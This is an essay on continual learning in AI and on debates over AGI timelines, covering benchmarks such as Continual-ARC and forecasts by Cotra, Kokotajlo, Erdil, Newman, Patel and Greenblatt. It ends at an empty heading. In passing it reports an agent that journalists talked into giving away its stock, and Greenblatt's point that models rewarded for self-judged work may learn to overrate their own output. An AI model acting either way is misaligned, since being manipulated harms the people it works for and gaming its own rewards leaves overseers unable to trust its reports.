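Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, published a more direct comparison in November. Their test uses ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A model meets 25 types of puzzle over 200 rounds. The same types keep returning with new grids, so a remembered answer is useless but a remembered rule helps. The model pays one point for each wrong answer and each example it requests, and 16 points if it fails. The benefit of learning is

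share saved = (cost without memory − cost with memory) ÷ cost without memory

After the 200 rounds, the researchers froze everything and measured this share on new grids of familiar types, then on grids of 100 unfamiliar types.

| System | Saved on familiar types | Saved on new types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B with its own notes | Nothing | Nothing |
| The same, with notes by a stronger model and expert guidance | 34% | Nothing measurable |
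| The same, with an automatic library of solution programs | 65% | 3%, within the margin of error |
| The stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with expert guidance | 74% | 7%, within the margin of error |
| Qwen3.5-9B with trained weights | 57% | 29% |

On familiar puzzles, notes and stored programs could match or beat trained weights, but only training made a model measurably better at new puzzles. This is the best evidence so far that learning in weights can add something that text does not.

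Part of the gain came from learning to use the agent software. Before training, Qwen handled the software so badly that it solved only 18 of the 100 new puzzles with it, compared with 31 in a simple question-and-answer loop. After training it solved about 50, but that is also clearly more than the 31 from the simple loop, so the gain wasn't only from recovering what the software had held back.

A bigger reservation is that Qwen had a stronger teacher. It learned by imitating how GLM, which had expert guidance, responded in the situations Qwen had got into. The best model has no stronger model to imitate, so it would have to learn from its own successes and failures. Lenton and colleagues tried two ways of training without a stronger teacher, and neither worked. When the same model learned from two users with different puzzles, the saving on new types rose to 40%, but learning from four users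 brought no further gain.

### The overhang argument

The overhang essay notes that models already have two very large memories, their weights and their context windows, but no way to move information from the context window into the weights. Titans and Hope are early attempts to connect the two. The essay argues that if such a method works at scale, developers could add it to systems that already have most of the other abilities, and performance on long tasks could jump as it did after reasoning training. "Overhang" refers to this existing ability, which a missing part might suddenly make far more useful.

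Nobody has published the necessary demonstration at frontier scale. The largest Titans model in the essay has 760 million weights. The largest Hope model trained from scratch has 1.3 billion weights and used 100 billion tokens. Its training took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly 1/130,000 of the compute in a large current training run. The Llama model is bigger, with 8 billion weights, but the new blocks were added only after its original training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has nearly 180 times as many weights as even the 9-billion-weight model in Lenton and colleagues' experiment.

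Small experiments don't show whether the results would improve or worsen in larger models. A larger model has more room for new knowledge, but Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Hope would also be harder to serve than Titans, because almost all of its weights can change for each user. The essay suggests starting with updates that many people can share, such as recent news or one company's code and documents. The company would then pay for one changing model instead of thousands.

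Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that models train on books, web pages and other documents, which rarely show somebody failing, getting feedback and gradually improving. On this view, a design that could learn how to learn may already exist, but it has never had the right training data. Collecting such data would be expensive, though a large company could probably afford it. Reinforcement learning could supply it instead, if developers had enough long tasks with reliable rewards.

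### Sholto Douglas's prediction for 2026

In August 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". He did not define "satisfying", and researchers disagree about what counts. The benchmark paper *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) includes agents that update stored text, weights or both. *Continual Learning in Transition* (August 2026) accepts that better notes and tools achieve part of the goal, but argues that engineers do much of that work by hand, so the system isn't yet learning autonomously.

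The research published by November 2026 does not support the prediction for learning in weights. The evidence comes from three kinds of sources, some stronger than others.

| Source | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Teams testing their own methods | Lin and colleagues and Behrouz and colleagues found much less forgetting | Small models and short tests |
| Comparisons of existing methods | Harrington and colleagues found no method that did well everywhere; Lenton and colleagues found gains on new puzzles | Models of 8 or 9 billion weights, and a stronger teacher for the best result |
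| Products | Companies offer fine-tuning, and their assistants keep notes on users | Neither feature makes a model learn from its daily work in its weights |

The looser definition helps Douglas only partly. Lenton and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three publicly available agent systems that keep notes. With their standard instructions, none of the systems saved a measurable amount, even on familiar puzzles. When the researchers told the agents exactly what to store and how to check it, the saving on familiar puzzles rose to between 62% and 72%, but there was still no measurable gain on new types of puzzle. The model could use a memory after being told how, but this falls short of learning on its own.

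Papers are a poor guide to which methods work inside AI companies, and a company with a good method might release it in a product without explaining it. To be convincing evidence that the method works, the product would have to update its weights from a customer's ordinary work for several months. Outside testers would then have to confirm that it had improved on new tasks, kept its old abilities and still passed its safety tests.

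## The 2023 dispute over whether long-term memory would arrive in time

Forecasters were arguing about memory when the best agents could only do tasks that take a person a few minutes. In November 2023, Habryka, Cotra and colleagues published *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written debate between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Each gave a median date for when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely, ignoring delays in adoption.

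| Forecaster | Median wait | Approximate date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 | Language models and a few years of tinkering should be enough |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2037 | The same route, but with larger models and more tinkering |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2065 | An even chance that compute-based forecasts miss something important |

### Training on long tasks

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from Cotra's 2020 forecast and Tom Davidson's later version of it. In 2020, Cotra had given a lot of weight to the possibility that a model must train on long tasks to become good at them. Such training takes a lot of compute because the model has to work through a whole task to get one example.

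Kokotajlo thought a model could learn mostly from short examples. He imagined 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each, or about 12 days. If each short example counts as one second, the short examples total 10^14 seconds, and the long tasks at most double that. Making all 100 trillion examples a million seconds long would multiply it by a million.

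By 2023, Cotra agreed that training on short tasks, plus tinkering, was the most likely route. The later practice of training models to reason fitted this view, since it at first used very little compute compared with the initial training. But it has mostly proved useful on tasks that take hours.

### Weak in-context learning

Cotra's main remaining doubt was about in-context learning, which she called "quite subhuman". When GPT-3 saw a few English sentences with French translations and then translated another, it already knew both languages and only had to recognise the task. GPT-4 could learn some new games, but she saw nothing in language models like the flexibility of humans, who evolved to hunt on the savannah and can run companies with the same brains.

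She didn't think AI needed long-term memory to transform the economy. Models gain a great deal of knowledge from training, and an agent could reason aloud about the lessons of its experience and store them in an external memory, much as agents keep notes today. But she expected each substitute to take extra work or a larger model, so four years looked too short to her.

Kokotajlo replied that GPT-4 was already good at programming. He couldn't believe that it would take ten years, or 10,000 times the training compute, to get from there to a system that works like a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times the speed. Cotra thought that gap was about right. It was less than two GPT generations, and she had repeatedly expected impressive abilities to become useful products sooner than they did.

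### Erdil's even chance

Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he fully accepted such models, he would more or less share Cotra's forecast. He saw no other clear path to human-level AI and expected a long wait if they were wrong.

A simple calculation shows how this produces a median of 40 years. Suppose the compute-based model gives an 80% chance within that time. The alternative then has to give 20%, because

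0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

Most of the difference between Erdil and Cotra therefore comes from how long Erdil expected to wait for unknown methods. Kokotajlo asked why the wait should last 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that he was giving the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. He gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

He said he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if a system trained on some kinds of video game became decent at an entirely new kind after about an hour of play.

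Erdil also thought that AI would perhaps win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and that single AI companies might have revenues of $30 billion a year within ten. AI systems reached a gold-medal score 20 months later, in July 2025. Early that year, Erdil had already said that mathematics and revenue were two to three times ahead of his expectations, and he cut his median from 40 years to 30. He didn't cut it further because progress had been roughly what he expected on staying coherent over long contexts and acting independently, the abilities closest to long-term memory.

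### Newman's objection and Kokotajlo's reply

Steve Newman, a software engineer with 35 years of experience, objected to the four-year forecast in the comments on the debate. He took as his test a software project that a reasonably skilled person finishes in a week. An AI that could replace 99% of remote workers would have to manage such a project, and he thought language models lacked two things it required. One was long-term memory. The other was exploratory work, in which a person tries an approach, finds that it fails and revises the plan. In *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, Newman traces the second gap to training on finished texts, which don't show how their writers outlined and revised them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.)

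Developers already had workarounds, such as retrieval for memory and chains of prompts for exploration, but Newman considered them too rigid for a messy week-long project. Training a model to do better would be hard because there was no large dataset of people's thinking over a day or a week of work, or during difficult debugging. He expected researchers to succeed eventually, but only with new techniques. Finding these techniques, scaling them and turning them into products within four years seemed to him "a heavy lift".

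Kokotajlo agreed that AGI would not arrive without progress on both. But he already saw significant progress, expected more within one to three years, and said he would admit to being "totally wrong about something" if none had come in four. He thought the supposed workarounds might be good enough after some years of experiments. Both men thought memory was necessary, but Newman expected it to delay AGI beyond 2027, while Kokotajlo expected it to be ready in time.

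Kokotajlo's three years ended in November 2026, and on this point he was right. The Bun port and Ryan Greenblatt's software projects would have taken people far more than a week, and the agents relied on files, retrieval and summaries, similar to the workarounds Newman had doubted. But tests could check this work, and agents that ran shops with similar tools made elementary mistakes. Newman's broader claim, that the two problems would not be well solved in a usable form by 2027, is still open.

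His argument about training data was partly right. Progress did need a new technique, but OpenAI released a model trained with one, o1-preview, only ten months after the debate. Models trained this way learn from their own attempts, so the shortage of human examples mattered less than he had expected.

The two tried to agree on a bet. Newman suggested measuring the longest task an AI coding assistant can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time the task would take an engineer who already knows the code. METR's usual time horizon can't settle this bet because it requires only 50% success and times people who are new to the code, both of which make the assistant look better. Newman also admitted that he didn't know how to design a direct test of long-term memory.

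### Planning delays and trend lines

Hofstadter's law holds that work always takes longer than expected, even when the planner has allowed for the law. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's schedule allowed little time for such delays, and Erdil thought the same of both Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. Erdil would correct for them by multiplying the expected time, whereas Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years.

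Kokotajlo explained that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong at each. A trend, by contrast, already includes past delays, so nobody projecting decades of improvement in computer chips halves the slope of the line to allow for poor planning.

His own forecast combined the two methods. The earliest scenarios were plans in which developers had nearly all the components and only had to assemble them. He could imagine this happening by 2025, two years away, and doubled that time to get 2027. Tripling it would give 2029. He accepted that doubling might be too little but rejected a tenfold correction, which would give 2043. If plans were that unreliable, he would ignore them and extrapolate trends, which suggested to him that AI would beat people on all existing benchmarks by about 2030.

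Newman accepted the distinction and said his objection applied only to the early scenarios. But the trend-based forecast covers only what the benchmarks measure, and the 2023 benchmarks did not test memory over months. Kokotajlo assumed that a model good enough to beat them all would probably be broadly capable. If models reach high scores without long-term memory, someone still has to build it, and the planning delay applies.

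### A schedule to check

Kokotajlo also wrote a six-stage scenario so that the three could say how each stage would change their minds. The last three columns give their probabilities of AGI by 2027 once that stage had happened.

| Stage and date | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the debate | | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024 | A larger model can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
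| 2. Third quarter of 2024 | Training turns it into a general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025 | A still larger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Third quarter of 2025 | An agent keeps learning from its customers' work and doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026 | Its successor does nearly all the AI research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
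| 6. Third quarter of 2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's probability jumps at stage 5 because he takes that stage to mean the AI could run almost the whole laboratory. He said his probability would be much lower if the AI could do only the research.

The scenario was a thought experiment whose timeline ran about a year ahead of Kokotajlo's median forecast. In a comment a few years later, he judged that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months behind schedule. The scenario had placed that stage about 21 months after the debate, so even a six-month delay would lengthen the time to reach it by less than 30%, far less than the doubling he had allowed for.

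His judgement seems fair for programming agents, but his stage 4 also includes a model that learns new skills as its customers' work accumulates. No AI company has publicly shown a leading model doing this. The slip has also grown since, because superintelligence did not arrive in the third quarter of 2026, though his median of 2027 leaves another year.

Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a more practical test. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't program, has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of them for him within four years, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15. The large software projects of 2026 support Kokotajlo's forecast, but an experienced programmer supervised the agents in each.

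### Newman's indicators

Newman returned to the question in early 2025, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* OpenAI's reasoning models had just produced striking results, but he saw "no obvious progress on long-term memory". He defined AGI as AI that can replace people at more than 95% of economic activity at a competitive cost, and described a slow and a fast path to it.

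On the slow path, AI does well at self-contained problems with clear answers and badly at almost everything else. Removing the remaining limits takes breakthroughs as large as the Transformer or reasoning training. These come only every few years, and by 2035 AI has not drastically changed the world. On the fast path, several breakthroughs come in quick succession. One probably lets models keep and revise their own notes, and another lets them learn continuously, so that an agent gets better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches.

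Newman estimated the earliest date for AGI from the pace of recent breakthroughs. The 22 months from GPT-4 to o3 had brought one major breakthrough, and he thought AGI needed several more. He therefore expected it to take at least twice as long, or 44 months, until about September 2028. He found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of that year without a lot of luck.

If the fast path was right, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. The table compares some of these indicators with the evidence so far.

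| Indicator | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving | Yes. The record on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year |
| Agents complete long tasks in real use | Yes in software, but with poor results in shops |
| Agents find and use outside knowledge | Yes when people tell them what to store, much less reliably on their own |
| Agents resist trickery | Not reliably. Journalists talked one into giving away its stock |
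| A breakthrough in continuous learning | None that a company has publicly shown in a leading model |

Progress has been faster than on Newman's slow path, but it doesn't fully match the fast one. Agents learned to use notes through many small improvements in models and software, not through a single discovery like reasoning training. Newman had allowed for this, expecting that gradual progress could sometimes cross an unnoticed threshold and suddenly make a system far more useful. In July 2026, Wiblin still listed the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

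### Greenblatt's estimate for January 2027

Greenblatt replied with a nearer milestone that might not require a breakthrough. To meet it, an AI system would have to take over the vast majority of a research engineer's job at an AI company, and the company's researchers would have to get as much done as if all its staff worked ten times as fast. He put the chance of this by January 2027 at about 20%, or 25% with some extra time for people to adopt the system. Research would speed up by less than ten times, because it also needs compute for experiments.

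He thought developers could plausibly reach the milestone by scaling existing approaches, although full automation would probably need new components. Newman doubted this because of the work that AI could not do. If AI handles a share f of a job and does it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If AI does half the job ten times as fast, the whole job speeds up only 1.8 times. An AI that works 30 times as fast would have to handle 93% of the work for a tenfold speedup. Newman expected the last part of the work to depend on taste and tacit knowledge, and thought an AI that could do it would already be close to AGI.

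Greenblatt answered that researchers can change what they work on. If they divide their time equally between two lines of research that are about equally useful, and AI speeds up only one of them thirtyfold, the formula gives a 1.9-fold gain. If everyone moves to the faster line, the gain could exceed tenfold, depending on how soon returns there diminish. He guessed that such shifts would make about a twofold difference in practice.

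He also compared the AI to almost free junior staff who work day and night at ten times human speed. In Newman's experience, supervising junior programmers sometimes took more effort than doing the job himself, and he had never led a team that produced much more than five times what he could alone. Another commenter objected that AI companies were short of compute and good judgement, and that they could already have hired more engineers if they needed them.

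Greenblatt argued that a week's work might fit into the context window. In that time, an AI might write up to 20,000 lines of code and commands, or 200,000 tokens at ten tokens per line, and read not much more than that. The total of around 400,000 tokens is well within a million-token window. An AI company could also keep training its model on its staff's use of it. But he acknowledged that models might not use their context as well as people use long-term memory.

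As of December 2026, the estimate has a few weeks left. In Greenblatt's own tests in 2026, agents made little progress on a hard AI research task, which doesn't suggest that the milestone is close. But he tested public models, and as Newman pointed out, outsiders may not be able to see how much AI speeds up research inside a company. A miss would be little evidence about Greenblatt's judgement, because he thought one was 80% likely.

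### Newman in August 2025

By August 2025, Newman was less sure what was missing. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he still suspected that AI lacked memory and continuous learning, along with judgement and insight. He compared a model to a new employee who has to look up everything: "Everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job." But ChatGPT already had a form of memory, and he admitted that he could not say exactly what the gap was.

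He had also made his argument about training on long projects more precise. In reinforcement learning, a model learns roughly one bit from each attempt: whether it succeeded. If a project takes a month, it learns about one bit a month. But developers can run many attempts at once, and agents finish some projects much faster than people, as the Bun port showed. The objection is therefore strongest for projects that depend on slow events in the outside world, such as whether customers return.

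Splitting a long project into short tasks would give more feedback, but Newman thought it would lose much of what makes experience valuable. A programmer who finishes one part also understands the rest a little better, and 20 such small insights may lead to a new plan for the whole project. If a separate agent does each part and then discards its memory, no agent accumulates these insights.

Newman doubted that longer context windows could solve this, partly because they required so much computation. That reason is weaker now that newer designs handle long contexts with far less. His other reason was that people can set memories aside, recall them and consolidate them as needed, which he thought language models could not do.

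He also questioned whether models learn new ideas from their context at all, because they still struggled with ARC puzzles, which give only a few examples of each rule. Leading models have since solved nearly all of the original puzzles. This is some progress towards the flexibility that Cotra and Erdil found lacking, but working out one puzzle's rule is a much smaller task than learning a job.

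## The dispute since 2025 over learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, on which he interviews AI researchers, Dwarkesh Patel argued that models can't hold most office jobs until they learn from their work as people do. He thought this kind of learning was still years away. His claim was more definite than that of Newman, who admitted two months later that he couldn't say exactly what was missing. Several researchers who expect faster progress replied to Patel, and their forecasts differed from his more in the order of events than in the dates.

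### Patel's argument

Patel thinks employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. His video editors became very good because they noticed many small things themselves and thought hard about what his audience likes.

Language models don't improve with experience on the job. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast that used models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might start lower but would get better with practice, while all he could do for the model was keep rewriting its instructions. The model did adapt within a session, and its suggestions became good after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it kept none of this for the next session.

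He also argued that written instructions can't make up for this. Suppose a saxophone teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying. However good the notes become, no beginner will play well from reading them. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but somebody would have to build a separate training environment for every small part of an editor's job.

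Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on the podcast that even then companies would automate such work within five years, because they could easily collect data on each task. Patel accepted this for many separate tasks, but he thought an AI that never gets to know a particular firm can't work there as an employee.

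The saxophone example understates how useful notes are, because every student in it is a beginner, whereas every copy of a model starts with all the general skill from its training. A closer comparison is a professional saxophonist who reads notes about a new band. She can learn the band's songs and habits from them, but not a style she has never practised. Similarly, in the Continual-ARC experiment, only training the weights measurably helped with new types of puzzle.

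### Even-odds dates

Patel made two predictions on which he would bet at even odds. The first was that by 2028 an AI would do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the return. The second was that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

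Both dates rest on loose analogies. He thought AI's use of computers through their screens was at the stage language had reached with GPT-2, which came four years before GPT-4. He saw no obvious way to add learning on the job to current models, but GPT-1 had appeared only seven years earlier, and another seven years seemed long enough to find one. He also expected the chance of success per year to fall after 2030, because training compute can't keep growing more than fourfold a year, so the wait could be long if the breakthroughs haven't come by then.

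Bricken and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected an agent that could do someone's taxes by the end of 2026. Patel bet against it, partly because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. In mid-2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he still found progress on computer use much slower than on programming, which favours his forecast over theirs.

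He had also argued that progress was slow because a skill has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, which means that a model can repeat the same situation many times in parallel. Software can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried to practise the same checkout. Developers can build copies of websites for agents to practise on, but so far this has taken a lot of manual work.

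### Greenblatt: a gap in degree

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay, including a date of roughly 2032 for dramatic change, but in a comment below it he disputed the claim that reinforcement learning differs in kind from how people learn. He thinks a person at work mostly notices that something went well or badly, from a colleague's reaction or the result, and adjusts. He argues that an AI could adjust its weights on the same evidence.

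According to Greenblatt, models do this worse for two reasons. They are poor at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for work they judge to be good, because they may then learn to produce work that they overrate. They also learn little from each example. He considers both differences quantitative, and both were shrinking.

He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made it an easy product feature. He also thought something other than learning held models back on most useful tasks. In programming, for example, they still couldn't match a person given three hours. The large software projects of 2026 removed much of that limit, so his argument now implies that a lack of learning holds models back in more jobs than when he wrote it.

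Patel later tried to measure the gap between people and models in learning from examples. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, 165,000 times as many. Patel estimates that the ratio for leading models is close to a million to one.

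Larger models learn more from each token, but the Chinchilla formula limits how far this can go. At the best balance of model size and data, the error from limited size is β/α times the error from limited data. An infinitely large model has no error of the first kind, so it can reach the same loss with less text. The saving is

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

with the values of α and β that the Chinchilla team measured. Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny beside a gap of 100,000 or a million. If the formula holds that far, more scaling of current designs can't give a model a person's ability to learn from little data.

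However, the calculation applies to initial training, and Greenblatt thinks better continual learning may well come through the context window, where models learn from far fewer examples. He also expects developers to get around the weakness. They can build many practice environments, apply a lot of compute to scarce feedback, and teach a skill once for millions of copies to use.

Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation, so a training run of 10^27 FLOP equals more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model learned as much per FLOP as a person does, such a run would make it vastly superhuman. He therefore expects AI to take over AI research before it learns on the job as well as the best people.

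In Patel's August 2026 interview *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt gave an example of how the gap was closing. He estimated that a leading model could understand a large, unfamiliar program within an hour about as well as a person could after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who had worked on it for two years. He thought Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had matched what a person would understand after perhaps a day.

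Going from one working day to about 15 in the 16 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a doubling every four months. Reaching two years, or roughly 500 working days, would take another five doublings, which the trend would complete in early 2028. But the inputs are offhand guesses, and a programmer may gain a different kind of understanding in the second year than in the first month.

### Lambert: better context instead of human-like learning

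Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejected the comparison with people. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compared AI to aviation, arguing that engineers had long stopped trying to build a bird and were now improving an aeroplane. He argued that language models reason, though not as people do, and expected systems built from them to learn continually in their own way too. He thought continual learning got more attention from researchers than it deserved, since scaling existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from it "for free".

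He was referring to context. Models already infer a great deal from small hints, and ChatGPT's memory feature had become much more useful to him. He thought this would start to look like magic with the stronger models he expected within 18 months. He also denied that AI has to replace whole workers. He thought models that make people more productive would be enough for progress to continue, and that they already counted as AGI.

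Developers have mostly taken his approach. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* notes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. The spread of coding agents from late 2025 also fits his view, because it came from better models and software around them.

AI companies' revenue also supports him. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualized revenue of over $200 billion by the end of that year. The revenue was arriving about four years early, without significant progress on continual learning. It is still only about one percent of the tens of trillions of dollars a year that Patel says companies pay knowledge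 workers.

Patel takes the case for context seriously. If an employee needs six months to become useful, he asks, why not fit those six months into the window? His main objection is the amount of storage. In Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, each token in the window takes up 320 KB. The weights store what the model learned from 15 trillion tokens, which is only

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion = 0.075 bits per token

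The window therefore uses about 35 million times as much space per token. Patel thinks the compression helps, because a learner who can't keep everything has to find general patterns. A model that stores every detail would be like the rare people who remember long tables of numbers but struggle with abstractions.

Newer designs weaken the part of this argument that concerns memory use. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token, less than a 300th of what Llama needs, though still almost 100,000 times the 0.075 bits. The argument about abstraction doesn't depend on memory use. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar point. Its author tells a reader that evidence can only help a learner choose among ideas it is able to represent, so a longer context won't supply the right idea if the learner can't represent it.

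### Kokotajlo: automated coding first

Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Patel that AI would need a better way to learn, but expected it to be found sooner. In his comment on Patel's essay, he gave an even chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to program better than the best human engineers by early 2028, about when Patel expected it to do the taxes. He thought AI would then speed up research on algorithms, take over the rest of AI research, and accelerate progress further. A learning method that would otherwise come in 2032 could then arrive later in 2028.

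He also described a crude early version. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he had published with colleagues that April, a company fine-tunes its model every week, and eventually every day, on new data that increasingly comes from real work. More elegant methods follow within months.

For the reply to hold, research would have to run at nearly five times its normal speed on average, starting as soon as AI could program well, because moving a result from 2032 to the end of 2028 means doing about four years' work in less than one. Greenblatt's median estimate in August 2026 was similar, at four or five years of progress in one year, but he expected that pace only once AI had automated all AI research, around 2030 or 2031.

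On Greenblatt's dates, the same mechanism has much less effect. If full automation came at the start of 2031, and people would otherwise have found the method in the middle of 2032, a fivefold speed-up would shorten the remaining 18 months to less than four, so the method would arrive about 14 months early. Most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Patel is therefore about when AI can do research, and how soon faster coding speeds up that research.

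Kokotajlo later moved his own dates back, to around 2029 according to a comment under *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Andrej Karpathy*. The comment quotes him as giving perhaps an 8% chance each year to a breakthrough, such as online learning, that would lead to superhuman coding within a year or two. At that rate, the chance of a breakthrough is 34% over five years and reaches 50% after a little more than eight. Here he treats a new way of learning as a possible shortcut to automated coding, whereas in his 2025 comment he treated it mainly as a result.

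Patel rejected the idea that automated researchers would find the missing method. He called it "super implausible" that systems without a child's basic ability to learn would find an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. He also thought the companies' behaviour showed that they did not expect the method soon, because they pay experts to teach models spreadsheets and slides. That training would be pointless if models were about to learn such things by themselves.

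Neither point is decisive. Researchers can design a machine with abilities they lack themselves, although research that takes months draws on accumulated experience. A company that expects to automate research in three years needs products to sell in the meantime.

Scott Alexander argues that even a search by human researchers might not take long. In May 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a years will probably last about as long again:

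chance that the wait exceeds t years = a ÷ (a + t)

The Transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for another advance of that size is nine more years, with a 25% chance of three years or less. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of about five years or less. He adds that a new method could grow quickly because the chips to run it already exist.

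The rule uses no information about the problem itself, and its estimate depends on which earlier advance one chooses. Starting from reasoning training in 2024 would give a median of only two years. The rule is useful mainly for countering the assumption that if a new method is necessary, it must be many decades away.

### Can AI do the research?

The public evidence that AI speeds up AI research is strongest for programming. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code. Wiblin points out that programming is only one part of research and takes up a shrinking share of the staff's time as AI takes it over. The share of code that AI writes therefore doesn't directly measure how much faster research progresses.

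Greenblatt titled one article *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. His later estimate of 2030 or 2031 suggests he didn't think it had. In August 2026, he judged that models could match mediocre machine-learning researchers, which doesn't help much because good ones do most of the valuable work. Jack Clark of Anthropic had become more confident. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he wrote that he now believed AI research would be automated from end to end, and called this a "reluctant view" because its implications were so large.

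Much of AI research has features that suit reinforcement learning. A developer can ask a model to train a small network to a given loss as fast as possible, and software can measure the result. Unlike in mathematics, partial success is visible, because a researcher trying to halve the training time can see when they are halfway there. Greenblatt also says that innovations usually add up without interfering with one another, though the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues suggest otherwise.

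He expects the most trouble with decisions about very large experiments, which a company can run only a few times. He says GPT-4.5 was a disappointment and that he has heard of other large runs that went badly. Companies now do more of their work on smaller models so that they can try more ideas. Some of the failures apparently came from subtle bugs. He thinks developers could train models to find such bugs by planting examples in small training programs.

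Large experiments matter more when a method's benefit grows with compute. A company that can spend 10^27 FLOP a year on research could run a million experiments of 10^21 FLOP, a thousand of 10^24, or ten of 10^26. Automated researchers could plan the million small experiments much faster than people, but the company would still have enough compute for only ten of the largest.

A small experiment can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a method's compute-efficiency gain grows with the cube root of compute and reaches 100-fold at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP, a million times less, the method gives no improvement, so it looks useless. Below that, it makes the model worse. A researcher could test it at several sizes and notice that the disadvantage shrinks as compute grows. This is easier for a change that lowers the loss than for a memory method whose value shows up only after weeks of work.

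Forethought compares such methods to a series of pools that become accessible as compute grows. If compute stays fixed, researchers can search only the pools already accessible, so algorithmic progress will be slower than in the past.

But Forethought says the argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If past progress depended on which pools were open, we can infer little from it about later pools. Automated researchers with 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that nobody can discover with 10^27. How the argument affects Kokotajlo's reply therefore depends on whether a good memory method can already be found at today's scale, which nobody knows.

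Greenblatt has estimated how much progress would have to come from better algorithms and data without more chips. He thinks today's methods could train a model somewhat better than GPT-4 with about the compute used for GPT-3. If so, more than six years of better algorithms and data are equivalent to about three years of overall progress. He estimates that five years of overall progress on fixed compute would take roughly eight years of algorithmic progress.

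The two sides interpret the history of reasoning training differently. Greenblatt believes researchers could have got interesting results with GPT-3 if they had got all the details right, and that compute later made up for poor settings. If so, fast researchers who write bug-free code would have found the method years earlier. Forethought thinks the method works badly or not at all below a certain scale, so even excellent researchers might have had to wait for stronger models.

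Better theory won't settle this soon. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says that earlier studies relied on flawed data and on a model that depends mainly on the return to research, which is how much extra research effort raises software efficiency. Each improvement in AI researchers leads to a larger one if returns are high, but the process slows down if they are low, even with many more researchers.

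### What leading researchers think is missing

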